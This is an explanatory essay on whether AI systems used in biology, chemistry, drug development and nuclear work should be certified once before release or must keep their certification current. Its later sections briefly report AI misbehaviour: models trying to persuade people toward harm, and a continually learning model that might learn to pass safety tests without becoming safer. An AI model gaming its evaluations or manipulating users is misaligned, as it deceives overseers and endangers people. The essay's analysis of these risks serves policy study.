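# One-time and ongoing safety certification of AI systems in high-consequence science

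## What a safety certificate covers, and which scientific uses of AI are at stake

Safety certification is a formal statement, by a body independent of the supplier, that a product or system met stated requirements when that body assessed it. Electrical goods, aircraft and medical devices all go through some version of it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in biology, chemistry, drug development and nuclear work, where a mistake or a malicious user could hurt a great many people. Governments and developers therefore have to decide whether an AI system in these fields can be declared safe once, before release, or whether the approval should lapse unless its holder keeps testing the system, monitoring its behavior and controlling changes to it.

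### Certification and its neighbours

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It defines certification as a "third-party attestation", meaning a statement that something fulfils specified requirements, made by an organisation that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the thing. A maker's statement about its own product is only a "declaration", and so is an AI developer's announcement that its own model is safe. The standard counts consumer-protection regulators among the parties with a user interest, so a drug regulator's approval falls outside the strict definition, and the standard has no name for it. A looser sense that covers both regulators and private certifiers suits AI better.

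A licence is a permission, whereas a certificate reports the outcome of an assessment. The two merge when a government forbids release without a certificate, and NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, describes the licensing of AI in just this way, as mandatory certification before release. (Approval regulation, under which a regulator requires tests and can refuse release on the strength of the results, is a scheme of this type.)

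Audits and evaluations supply the evidence for a certificate. An auditor gathers information about a product or an organisation and compares it with requirements set in advance. An AI evaluator measures what a model can do, especially what could cause harm. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, lists the usual methods: automatically marked question sets; "red-teaming", in which people or other models probe the model for harmful behaviour; and trials that compare how people perform a task with and without the model's help. Before a good evaluation result can lead to a certificate, somebody has to decide whether it meets a requirement and sign that decision.

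Monitoring means measuring the system and its use in operation, after release. The nearest term in the ISO/IEC vocabulary is "surveillance", meaning repeated assessment that keeps a certificate valid. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that some certification programmes treat surveillance and renewal as optional.

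A safety certificate applies to a particular system in a particular setting, judged by the tests that existed on a given date. The certificate from the annual roadworthiness test for cars, for example, covers only "the condition of testable items at the time of the test", according to nidirect's *The MOT certificate*, a government guide for motorists in Northern Ireland. It is not evidence of the car's general mechanical condition, or of its condition a week later. The choice of test items matters as much as the date. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element is of little use to a buyer who wants an electrically safe pot.

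Even the first of these, the system, is hard to define for AI. An AI model is a set of numbers, called parameters, that a developer has adjusted by training on data. Scientists usually work with a configured system, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use. European law makes a similar distinction. In its guidance on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission explains that an AI agent (software in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions) will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, since it usually has an interface. Two laboratories can run the same model in very different systems, such as a chat window and a program that moves liquids with a robot. A certificate for the model alone would therefore omit most of what either laboratory needs to know.

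### From a single test to constant checking

Certificates also differ in what can end them. At one extreme, one-time certification is given before release, with no expiry and no duty to repeat the assessment. A university degree works like this. Universities don't re-examine their graduates, although employers do look at what graduates have done since.

Ongoing certification stays valid only while its holder meets set conditions, which can take several forms. Under periodic renewal, as in the car test, the certificate expires after a year whether or not the car has changed. Event-triggered re-evaluation follows a change or an incident. For example, a householder who adds a new circuit needs an electrician to test the new wiring, however recent the last certificate for the house. Continuous monitoring is the most extensive form. A pharmacy, for instance, keeps a thermometer running in its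 vaccine fridge, and if the temperature leaves the permitted range, staff set the stock aside until somebody has checked it.

Certification vocabulary has been expanding to reflect these differences. "Suspension" and "withdrawal" of a certificate are older terms, but ISO/IEC added "expiry" and "restoration" only in the 2020 edition.

Real schemes mix one-time and ongoing certification. In the United States, an approved private body must certify a radio transmitter before sale. As Carnahan and Phelps describe, that body must then test samples from suppliers or the market and report to the regulator every year. This arrangement suits mass-produced hardware, where the main worry is that later copies will fall short of the one that passed. Copies of an AI model are identical unless somebody alters them, so the worry is more about what people attach to the model and what they ask it to do.

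### Five scientific uses

Large language models learn mainly from text and can answer questions on almost any subject. Scientists already use them for advice on designing experiments in biology and chemistry. Biological design tools are more specialised. They learn from biological data, such as protein structures or genetic sequences, and predict or propose new proteins, genomes or other material. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, no third party had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on sequence or structure data. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release.

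Agents that run automated laboratories do more than give advice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the agent represents what is known, selects the next experiment, has robots carry it out and uses the results to choose again. One such laboratory, A-Lab, has synthesised inorganic materials this way, and another, SAMPLE, has designed, built and tested proteins.

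In drug development, a company may use a model to predict how patients will respond to a dose and then submit the prediction to a regulator as part of its evidence for approval. An error in the model could affect everyone who later takes the drug, even though the model is not used to treat them directly. Nuclear engineers can use models to predict wear in a plant's components or to help plan how to load fuel, where an undetected error may affect the reactor's safety.

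Researchers increasingly combine these uses. A language model can help a less experienced researcher operate a biological design tool, and either can connect to an automated laboratory. Pannu and colleagues found that none of the small studies then available had measured how such combinations change the risk. Certifying each part separately would not provide that measurement.

### Inside one automated laboratory

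In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, published an unusually detailed account of a system that connected GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to Ginkgo's laboratory. They used it to look for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, a method of making proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals without growing living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the following parts of the system.

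| Part | Role in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 designed the mixtures, interpreted the results and wrote laboratory notes |
| Tools and data | Results from earlier rounds; from the fourth round also the internet, a computer, analysis software and fuller laboratory records |
| Design check | Code that rejected any design with the wrong layout, missing controls or impermissible volumes |
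| Control software | Ginkgo's Catalyst program ran the instruments, using procedures that Ginkgo's staff had written |
| Robots | Carts with one instrument each, a robotic arm and a track for moving samples between carts |
| Materials | Cell extract, DNA and a stock of chemicals |
| People | Staff chose the goal and the limits, then prepared, loaded and unloaded materials |

Each design went from the model through the check to the control software and the robots, and the measurements went back to the model for the next round. Over six months the project tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates (small trays of wells). GPT-5 designed six rounds, which accounted for 480 of those plates and 29,527 of the mixtures. The cheapest recipe made the test protein, a fluorescent protein that laboratories often use as a benchmark, for $422 a gram, compared with a previous best of $698, and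 with a 27% higher yield. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the work.

GPT-5 was the model in every round, but the system around it kept changing. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 new tools and a paper by the rival group that held the record, and also used better DNA and cell extract. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the record, called the new recipe broadly similar to his own and found it hard to tell how much his published work had helped. With so many changes at once, nobody can attribute the gain to the model. An assessor who had tested GPT-5 for a certificate in the first round, when it had no tools or data, would have learned little about the system used three rounds later.

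The setting of use was narrow too. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, six were produced in quantities visible on a standard gel, and a different assay detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the results concern one protein and one cell-free system, and that people still had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents. A certificate would need to include those conditions to stay within what the experiments support.

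### Error and misuse

Harm from error and harm from misuse require different tests. Harm from error occurs when people rely on a wrong output or action. Harm from misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses the system to do damage, in which case the system may be working exactly as designed.

Two of the 480 plates in the Ginkgo experiments had small, clear design errors. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, which took the total above the permitted 20 microlitres. In the other, a unit conversion mistake left every well with only glucose and ribose, and no protein formed. The team could recognise and count these errors because a right answer existed. After the buffer mistake, they added a rule to the design check to prevent it from recurring.

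That error rate of two in 480, under 1%, is for GPT-5 and the automatic check together. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed because some of them failed the check and never reached a robot. Without the check, the error rate would have been higher. The stakes also depend on what the system controls. These mistakes wasted two plates, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can also damage equipment or create a safety hazard.

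Some errors cannot be found by checking against an answer key. GPT-5 offered reasons why certain ingredients raised the yield, which Smith and colleagues called only plausible and in need of experiments. The problem is general enough that the agenda for the National Academies' *Science of Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Life Sciences and Biotechnology* (2026), a September conference in Washington, included AI-generated knowledge that fixed answer keys cannot check. Still, more experiments can often settle whether a scientific claim was right.

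More experiments of that sort do not settle the question of misuse. Much biological knowledge is dual use, so the same correct advice may help one person develop a vaccine and another prepare an attack. OpenAI acknowledged that the protein results may have implications for biosecurity. A tester has to ask who the user is, what they already know, what equipment they have and how much the model adds to what an internet search would give them. A trial with student volunteers gives some idea of what a novice could do, but it is a weaker guide to what a trained virologist could do, and no certifier can recruit a sample of real attackers.

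Reducing a model's mistakes can increase the risk of misuse, because a more accurate model is more useful to everybody, including people who should not have it. A high accuracy score is therefore no evidence of safety against misuse, and a certificate has to specify which of the two harms its issuer examined. The remedies also differ. The design check in the Ginkgo laboratory could stop an impossible plate regardless of who requested it, whereas protection against misuse depends much more on who has access and what the system will refuse to do for them.

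There are three main views on certifying such systems. Some people want a strict test before release, so that a developer must show that a system is safe before it can harm anyone. Others want ongoing certification because they think an approval is useful only while testing, monitoring and control of changes keep it current. A third group would rely on neither, because they doubt that tests and monitoring can show how a system will behave or who will misuse it.

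## The case for a strict test before release

People who want a strict test before release usually have drug approval in mind. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its trial results and approved it. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), proposals for an "FDA for AI" go back to at least 2017. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models and require them to pass specific tests before deployment.

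"FDA for AI" is a loose metaphor. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe what such a regime would consist of and what it needs to work, without advocating it. They make no judgement on whether this kind of regime has served medicine well, and they doubt that it would currently fit the most advanced AI models.

### Testing joined to a veto

Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, combines mandatory testing with a veto, usually over release, based on the results. Neither is enough by itself. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report certain test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on them. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, 2026). A cap on taxi licences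 has the opposite fault, because it lets a city keep drivers out without testing how they drive.

Testing and a regulator's veto work better together because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company does. Suppose a company would release a product once it was 80% confident that the product was safe, since further tests cost money and delay sales. The regulator earns nothing from those sales and may want 95%. Without a veto, the company stops at 80% and files a report. A veto forces it to keep testing until the evidence reaches 95% or give up the product. The percentages are invented, but the reasoning comes from mathematical models of drug approval, which Carpenter and Ezell accept are simplifications. They add that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments rather than the regulator's decision.

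A regulator's veto also affects how firms test. A company whose results will decide its application has good reason to use methods the regulator trusts. Drug companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because they earn most from their newest products and will soon apply again. A large AI company that is always preparing a new model would be in much the same position, but a university laboratory that publishes one model and moves on to another subject would not.

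The AI Now Institute argues that a regulator has more power over a company before release than after, because the company needs its approval to enter the market. The institute calls this control of market entry the FDA's "big stick". After release, the product is earning money and the regulator has to build a case against it. Fines do little to restore the regulator's power, because the largest technology companies can budget for them.

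Drug regulation gives this argument some support. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies after approval. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. One year's approvals are a small sample, but the same companies had finished the trials required before they could sell the drugs.

The FDA gained the power to block drugs before sale only after people had died. A 1906 US law let officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but gave them no say beforehand over most medicines. After a poisonous medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, killed more than a hundred people, a 1938 law required manufacturers to submit proof of safety before sale. The best-known success of this power is the FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, a treatment for morning sickness that other countries had approved and that caused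 severe birth defects. But thalidomide is a single case, and it is much harder to count the patients who suffered because a regulator delayed a good drug.

American AI developers do not currently need government approval before release, since the executive order of June 2026 that called for voluntary government testing rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A draft bill from the AI developer Anthropic would also leave the burden of proof with the government, whereas under approval regulation a developer must wait until it has made its case. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the bill, the Commerce Department could stop a release only by going to a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

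### Releases that nobody can undo

A drug regulator can correct some of its mistakes because side effects appear patient by patient. If doctors report enough of them, the regulator can withdraw the drug before most of its potential users have taken it.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters (or "weights") the developer has published. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot get them back, cut off a suspicious user or find out who has a copy. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for testing AI agents, warns that open-weight models need particular care because of "their irrevocability and lack of access control".

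Misuse makes this worse. A faulty drug has to reach many people to harm many people, but a model could do so by helping a single user cause an epidemic. Monitoring might detect the problem only after people were already ill. A regulator who wrongly holds a model back can release it the next year, but cannot reverse a mistaken release. If the possible harm is large enough, it can therefore be sensible to hold back a model that is probably safe.

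Publishing a model can't be undone, which is a good reason to require a strict test if the model could plausibly lead to very large harm. The argument is much weaker for other models. Publishing a model that gives an attacker nothing beyond the scientific literature is just as irreversible, but does no harm. Delay can also do permanent harm, if people die waiting for a treatment the model would have helped to find.

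Enough biological tools are open to make the question practical. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The rating took accessibility into account, which explains some of that overlap. Another study in the same report surveyed 375 biological AI tools and found that only 3% had any safeguards.

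A mistaken release is easier to correct when the model stays on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw access. But a model may be dangerous even before release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that an abandoned drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize it, while a thief can copy the weights of an unreleased model. Some proposals would therefore start oversight earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual path on which developers first notify the government of very large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval before they start. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator would have to judge plans and predictions, which are weaker evidence than the trial results in a drug application.

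### A proposal for biological models

The most developed version of this view for biology is *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science* in August 2024 by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues. It proposed that a US federal agency should have the power to have certain biological models independently evaluated before release, and to impose safety measures if needed. Three of the paper's ten authors had worked on Evo, a prominent model trained on genomes, so the proposal might affect their own work.

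The agency would test two kinds of model. The first kind is trained with very large computing resources on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data. One suggested threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, a figure from the executive order that the Trump administration has since revoked. The second kind needs less computing power but uses especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data on the genetics of pandemic spread. The second criterion matters because the computing threshold alone would have covered no model in operation in 2024. The AI Now Institute pointed out that the threshold was just above the largest AI model operating that year.

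Bloomfield and colleagues deliberately kept the scope narrow. They thought that trying to control a vast range of AI research would probably do more harm than good, and they expected that the models of the time would not pose a substantial risk on the tests they had in mind. They wanted rules in place before a dangerous model arrived. Regulators would have some freedom to change the scope, for instance to include models that can run laboratory experiments by themselves even without training on biological data. The rules would apply to companies as well as government-funded scientists.

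Testing whether a model can help create a pandemic pathogen might itself be dangerous, so evaluators would sometimes use a proxy. They might, for example, test whether an AI-controlled robotic laboratory could make a harmless pathogen without human help. They would also set the threshold in advance, perhaps as the percentage of steps the AI system had fully automated, to prevent later arguments about what counted as a fail.

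Drug regulators use proxies too. In cancer trials, a shrinking tumour often stands in for longer survival because researchers can measure it sooner. Carpenter and Ezell note that experts still debate the merits of approving drugs this way. Researchers can at least check later whether the patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. No responsible evaluator could run the equivalent check on a pandemic proxy, so a pass would depend more on expert judgement about how closely the harmless tasks resemble the dangerous ones.

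After the tests, officials would decide whether to restrict the model, perhaps by limiting who could use it or by requiring the developer to keep the weights private and offer access online. They would start from "a presumption toward openness". This is milder than drug approval, where the manufacturer has to prove safety. Evaluators would look for specific dangers, and the developer could release the model unless they found one. The milder rule is probably more workable, because no finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks every dangerous capability. But it would allow the release of a model with a dangerous capability that nobody thought to test for.

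Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to account for changes that other people make to an open-weight biological model after release, because later training can weaken its safeguards.

Some scientists have argued that a digital design is harmless until somebody turns it into physical material, so governments should instead concentrate on the companies that make DNA to order. Bloomfield and colleagues support compulsory screening of those orders but don't think it could catch everything. In 2024, no country legally required such screening.

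In the United States, requiring developers to seek approval before publishing weights could also conflict with free speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would survive a legal challenge because it gives developers enough procedural protection. The AI Now Institute treats the question as open.

Jassi Pannu, a co-lead author on the *Science* article, made a similar case to Congress in December 2025. She testified that developers were releasing more proficient biological models, often without basic safety assessments (Pannu, 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). She asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, define which capabilities in a narrow set of biological models are of concern. CAISI would develop methods for evaluating models before development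 and before release, and the results would determine the safeguards. For example, the rules might forbid publishing the code or weights of a general model for designing working viruses.

Pannu also wanted CAISI to review its list of concerning capabilities at least every six months. A fixed test would quickly fall behind the science, so a strict first test needs some updating. She did not ask for models that had passed under an older list to be retested.

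### The conditions that approval regulation needs

According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the firm responsible for it, and because there are established methods for measuring the risk. The regulator can also see that tests are taking place, and would probably notice if a company developed a product in secret. All of this is easier because the number of companies is manageable and because doctors and insurers mostly refuse to deal in unapproved drugs.

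A locked diagnostic model, whose parameters stay fixed while it is in use, meets these conditions fairly well. Regulators have generally preferred locked models in medicine. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that checks chest X-rays for disease. The product is a specific version of a file, and the contract names the company. Evaluators can run the program on thousands of X-rays from patients whose diagnoses doctors have already confirmed, and count the missed cases and false alarms. Because every hospital has the same version, the regulator can pool their results, much as it pools reports on a hip implant. The company needs hospitals to supply patient data and buy the finished program, so it would struggle to keep either the testing or the product secret. The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA's approach carries over best to a specific application, and much less well to a general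 model whose uses nobody can list in advance.

An open-weight biological design tool is a harder case. Its original weights are easy to identify, but after publication other people can train the model further or connect it to new tools, and the regulator has to decide when an altered copy becomes a new product. Test results for the original may be a poor guide to the copies, and reports about one copy may not apply to another.

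The original developers are often easy to find, since they tend to publish papers. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological sequence models and found that 83% had authors in four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany. Of the 20 models that used the most computing power, 18 had an American author. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a wider count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The smaller group is closer to the advanced models that the proposal would cover, so one government could begin with a large share of them, but not all. It would know very little about the people who later modify a published model.

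Measuring the risk is harder still. Regulators reviewing a new drug know to look for liver damage, and they have decades of data on how often it occurs and how severe it becomes. They have no such data on pandemics caused with the help of AI. Pannu and colleagues found no common industry approach to evaluating biological models for risk, and Pannu told Congress that experts still had no comprehensive shared view of which capabilities matter or how to test for them. Researchers have begun developing tests. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), for example, scores language models on how well they use protein design tools and proposes that a high score could be a reason for controlled access. Such a score does not measure the probability that someone will use the system to cause harm.

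A regulator also cannot easily see an AI developer's testing. A drug trial involves hospitals, patients and outside statisticians, and the company has to register the drug with the FDA before the trial starts. An AI developer can test a model in private as often as it likes and withhold the bad results. The independent evaluation that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would solve much of this problem, provided the evaluators knew the model existed.

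Whether they would know depends on how the developer trained it. Very large training runs need data centres, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies that own those centres could notice such runs. This would help with the first of the two kinds of model that Bloomfield and colleagues want to test, but not much with the second, which are smaller models trained on unusually sensitive data. For those, it may be better to monitor the data. Pannu proposed that researchers use the most sensitive pathogen data only inside secure computing environments, whose operators could presumably see who was training a model on it.

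The argument from irreversibility is strongest for models with published weights, which cannot be withdrawn, whereas a hospital can stop using a diagnostic program. But these models fit approval regulation worst, because it is harder to determine what the product is, who is responsible for it and what risk it poses.

Defenders of a strict test can reasonably argue that a regulator is best placed to act just before publication. At that point the tool is a single set of files held by one developer, and the regulator can ask for test results or tell the developer to keep the weights private. A week after publication, there may be thousands of copies, some of them altered, and no single person the regulator could hold to account. This argument assumes that the developer is within the regulator's reach and that testing can reveal whether a model is dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell think AI differs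 most from medicine on the second assumption, since medicine has large samples and well-defined risks.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug approval took most of a century to develop and drew on advances in statistics and pharmacology that nobody had planned for that purpose. Lighter rules, such as a duty to report incidents, could help regulators learn which risks they can measure. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach has a serious weakness, because the worst harm might come before regulators have learned enough.

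A regulator can require a strict first test and still check a product after approval. The FDA can require more trials after approving a drug, and it collects reports of side effects, inspects factories, revises labels and sometimes takes drugs off the market. The AI Now Institute wants regulators to monitor AI systems more actively than this, because a drug stays the same while many AI systems keep changing. Companies also have a reason to cooperate over a product that is already approved, since the regulator can refuse their next one. A regulator could combine the two kinds of check in the same way for a diagnostic program or a model that stays on its developer's computers, and withdraw approval if the reports were bad. Once a model's weights are published, the regulator can use bad reports to improve its next decision but cannot recall the copies, so nearly all the protection has to come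 from the first test.

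## The case for certification that must be kept current

Supporters of ongoing certification think that AI systems change too fast for a single test before release to be enough, however strict it is. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A safety certificate is tied to one system, one setting and the tests of its time.
2. With AI, all three change quickly.
3. In biology, chemistry, drug development and nuclear work, relying on an out-of-date certificate can be very costly.
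4. Approval should therefore lapse unless its holder shows that it still applies.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that people will not notice when a certificate has gone out of date. If they did notice, withdrawing the certificate at that point would be enough. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which covers fairness audits of models offered as online services, gives a reason to accept the assumption. Once the provider changes the model, the old audit result no longer describes it, but nothing in the result shows that it has expired.

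Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of what language models can do. It counted 17 changes in the top-ranked model from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that rate, a one-year certificate would outlast about seven leaders. GPT-5, the model in the Ginkgo laboratory, led for 61 days and had lost its place about four months before the results came out. GPT-5 Pro, from the same company, overtook it by less than half a point, well within the index's margin of error. Epoch treats any increase as a change of leader, so some of the changes mean little.

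The index also ranks models against each other, so a model can drop to second place without changing. A laboratory that still uses last year's model can keep its test results. The turnover matters because scientists have good reason to switch to a better model, and after each switch their certificate covers a model they no longer use.

### Updates by the developer

Most scientists who use a large language model do so through software that sends requests to a company's computers, and the company can change what runs there. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports an 18-month test of how such changes affected GPT models. The models were repeatedly asked to predict a material's bandgap, a property that helps determine whether it would suit a solar cell or a computer chip. After OpenAI changed the version behind the service on November 20, 2024, the standard measure of the predictions'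 error shifted by nearly half a unit within a day. A team screening thousands of materials that week could have ended up with two sets of predictions that it could not safely compare.

Asking for a specific version helps, but a provider can still change how it runs that version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model fixed to one version behaved differently in June and August. At the low-effort setting, it reasoned before answering in 59% of the June trials and none of the August trials. A drug company that had validated the model in June would have had a different system under the same name two months later.

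An AI system's safety can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. Part of any such difference may be noise, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. In an earlier comparison, one version of a GPT model gave different answers 7% of the time when researchers repeated the questions. None of the studies that *A Calibrated Instrument* reviews reported how small a change it could reliably detect.

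Updates can also make a model safer. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people to do harmful things. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice while the test was being designed. The researchers told Google about their results, and the latest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often in some of the worst categories, including physical violence. The old results therefore overstated how often the latest version would make such attempts. A rule that made every update wait for a new certificate would have kept the more dangerous version in use for longer.

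Researchers disagree about how much safety behaviour varies from one release to the next. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused requests less often than their predecessors. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found refusals fairly stable within a family of models, so testing one version could be a reasonable guide to the others. However, its comparison across generations used prompts about toxic language, so it may be weak evidence about requests involving pathogens. If refusals are also stable for those requests, a light check after each update would often be enough.

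### Tools, memory and permissions

Users can change what a system can do without changing the model. Biological design tools, for example, usually require expertise to operate, which has provided some protection against misuse. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven language models, acting as agents, could choose such tools and carry out basic operations with them.

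Many of the models scored at or near 80% when asked to name a suitable tool for a general function. They did worse when the question described a specific project, and most could not operate the tools consistently. Models available only through their developers' services also often refused requests or had them blocked by a filter. All the tests took place on computers, and nobody checked whether the resulting designs would work in a laboratory. The study therefore measured the first steps of using a tool and doesn't establish how much risk the models pose. But an assessor who tested the language model alone, and the design tool only with expert users, would have missed that the model can partly replace the expert.

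*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a system can become more capable while the model stays the same. Users can give it more computing time for each question, build better software around it, or connect it to restricted data and equipment. The paper cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. If a government laboratory connected a model to unpublished nuclear data, the developer could not have tested the combination beforehand, because it would not have had the data.

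Most additions matter much less than this. Goemans and colleagues accept that most systems built on advanced models do not extend what AI can do, and that ordinary tools and prompts do not change the safety assessment. Letting a certificate lapse whenever somebody added a calculator would waste a lot of effort. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which develops such models and might carry less of the burden if regulators paid more attention to its customers. Goemans and colleagues do say that oversight beyond the model should complement tests of the model, not replace them.

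An agent's memory can also change its behaviour. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that errors in stored notes can spread from one session to the next while the model's parameters stay fixed. If an agent in an automated laboratory recorded a wrong unit conversion in its notes, it could repeat the mistake in every later experiment, although the model would still pass its original test.

### New inputs and new users

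Engineers use "drift" to mean a change in performance caused by a change in a system's inputs or surroundings. For example, a drug company might use software to search doctors' notes for possible side effects, and the software would depend on doctors continuing to write in much the same way. But *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) points out that new diseases such as Zika bring new words, and that hospitals adopt new coding systems and record-keeping rules. It recommends regular revalidation for any system in long-term use.

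The same thing could happen in a nuclear plant. A model that learned to predict pump wear while the reactor ran at constant power might do badly once the operator began to vary the output with demand, even though nobody had changed the software. Its predictions might look as plausible as before.

A change of users can matter as much as a change of data. An experienced chemist may spot a bad suggestion that a student would follow, so an error rate measured with chemists understates the danger to students. The risk of misuse also depends on the users, so a certificate based on use by a small group of vetted researchers would not justify opening the same system to the public.

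### Abilities that people discover later

A certificate can go out of date even if the system, its inputs and its users stay the same, because people learn more about what the system can do. For example, researchers have shown that versions of the genome model Evo, after further training, can generate the genomes of new, working viruses that infect bacteria. A test of the published model might not have revealed this.

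Better ways of using a model can have a similar effect. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working through the problems. Its score in a certification test would therefore depend on how much text the assessor let it produce. Developers try to account for such improvements before release, but they cannot test everything that thousands of users will do afterwards.

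In biosecurity, Pannu proposes reviewing the list of concerning capabilities every six months, which would help regulators test new models. Under ongoing certification, developers would also have to retest models they had already released whenever the list underwent a major revision. Otherwise a model could remain certified for years after experts recognised a danger that its first test did not cover.

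### Models that learn in use

So far, large language models have mostly not learned from their users. The developer trains a model, freezes its parameters, tests it and releases it, and the test results apply until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers "continual learning", in which a model's parameters would change while people were using it. The day after an assessment, users would receive a slightly different model from the one tested, and after six months perhaps a very different one.

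The initiative uses the example of a coding assistant. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the model learns from whatever satisfies its users, it will gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. Something similar could happen in a biology laboratory, where most people who complain about a refusal are probably doing legitimate research.

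An institute that tests a frozen model for its ability to help with biological weapons can rely on the result until the next version. The initiative says the result for a model that keeps learning has a "half-life", but doesn't estimate how long it is. Testing more often might not help, because the model could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

What such a model had learned would also be hard to undo. An operator can delete a harmful document that an agent retrieves, but developers have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's parameters. Those parameters also contain the effects of the model's safety training, so learning a new task could accidentally weaken that training.

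These arguments are mostly about future systems. The initiative concedes that continual learning at scale has not reached the most advanced models and may be some way off. One obstacle, according to Goemans and colleagues, is that a model often gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. If developers overcome this, the case for one-time certification will be very weak for any model that learns in use, because its certificate would start to go out of date as soon as the model was put to use.

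### Watching what happens after release

Much of the support for ongoing checks comes from writing about monitoring that does not mention certificates. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue that many of AI's harms cannot be reliably anticipated before a model is available for use. A system's performance may change when somebody uses it for a new purpose or connects it to other software, and testing a system alone cannot show how it will interact with another. They want regulators to know who is using AI models, how, and what harm results.

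*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) adds that these kinds of information are most useful together. Suppose several hospitals report that an AI system has recommended dangerous doses of a drug. The incident reports alone do not show whether the system is unusually error-prone or just widely used. Records of use would show how many recommendations the system had made and in what circumstances the errors occurred. The regulator could use information about which other products contain the same model to work out whom else to warn.

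Experience in other industries suggests that collecting information is not enough. Stein and Dunlop, who call monitoring "not a silver bullet", note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow, and that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries. Neither work proposes that certificates should lapse, but a lapse would be one way to ensure that bad reports have consequences.

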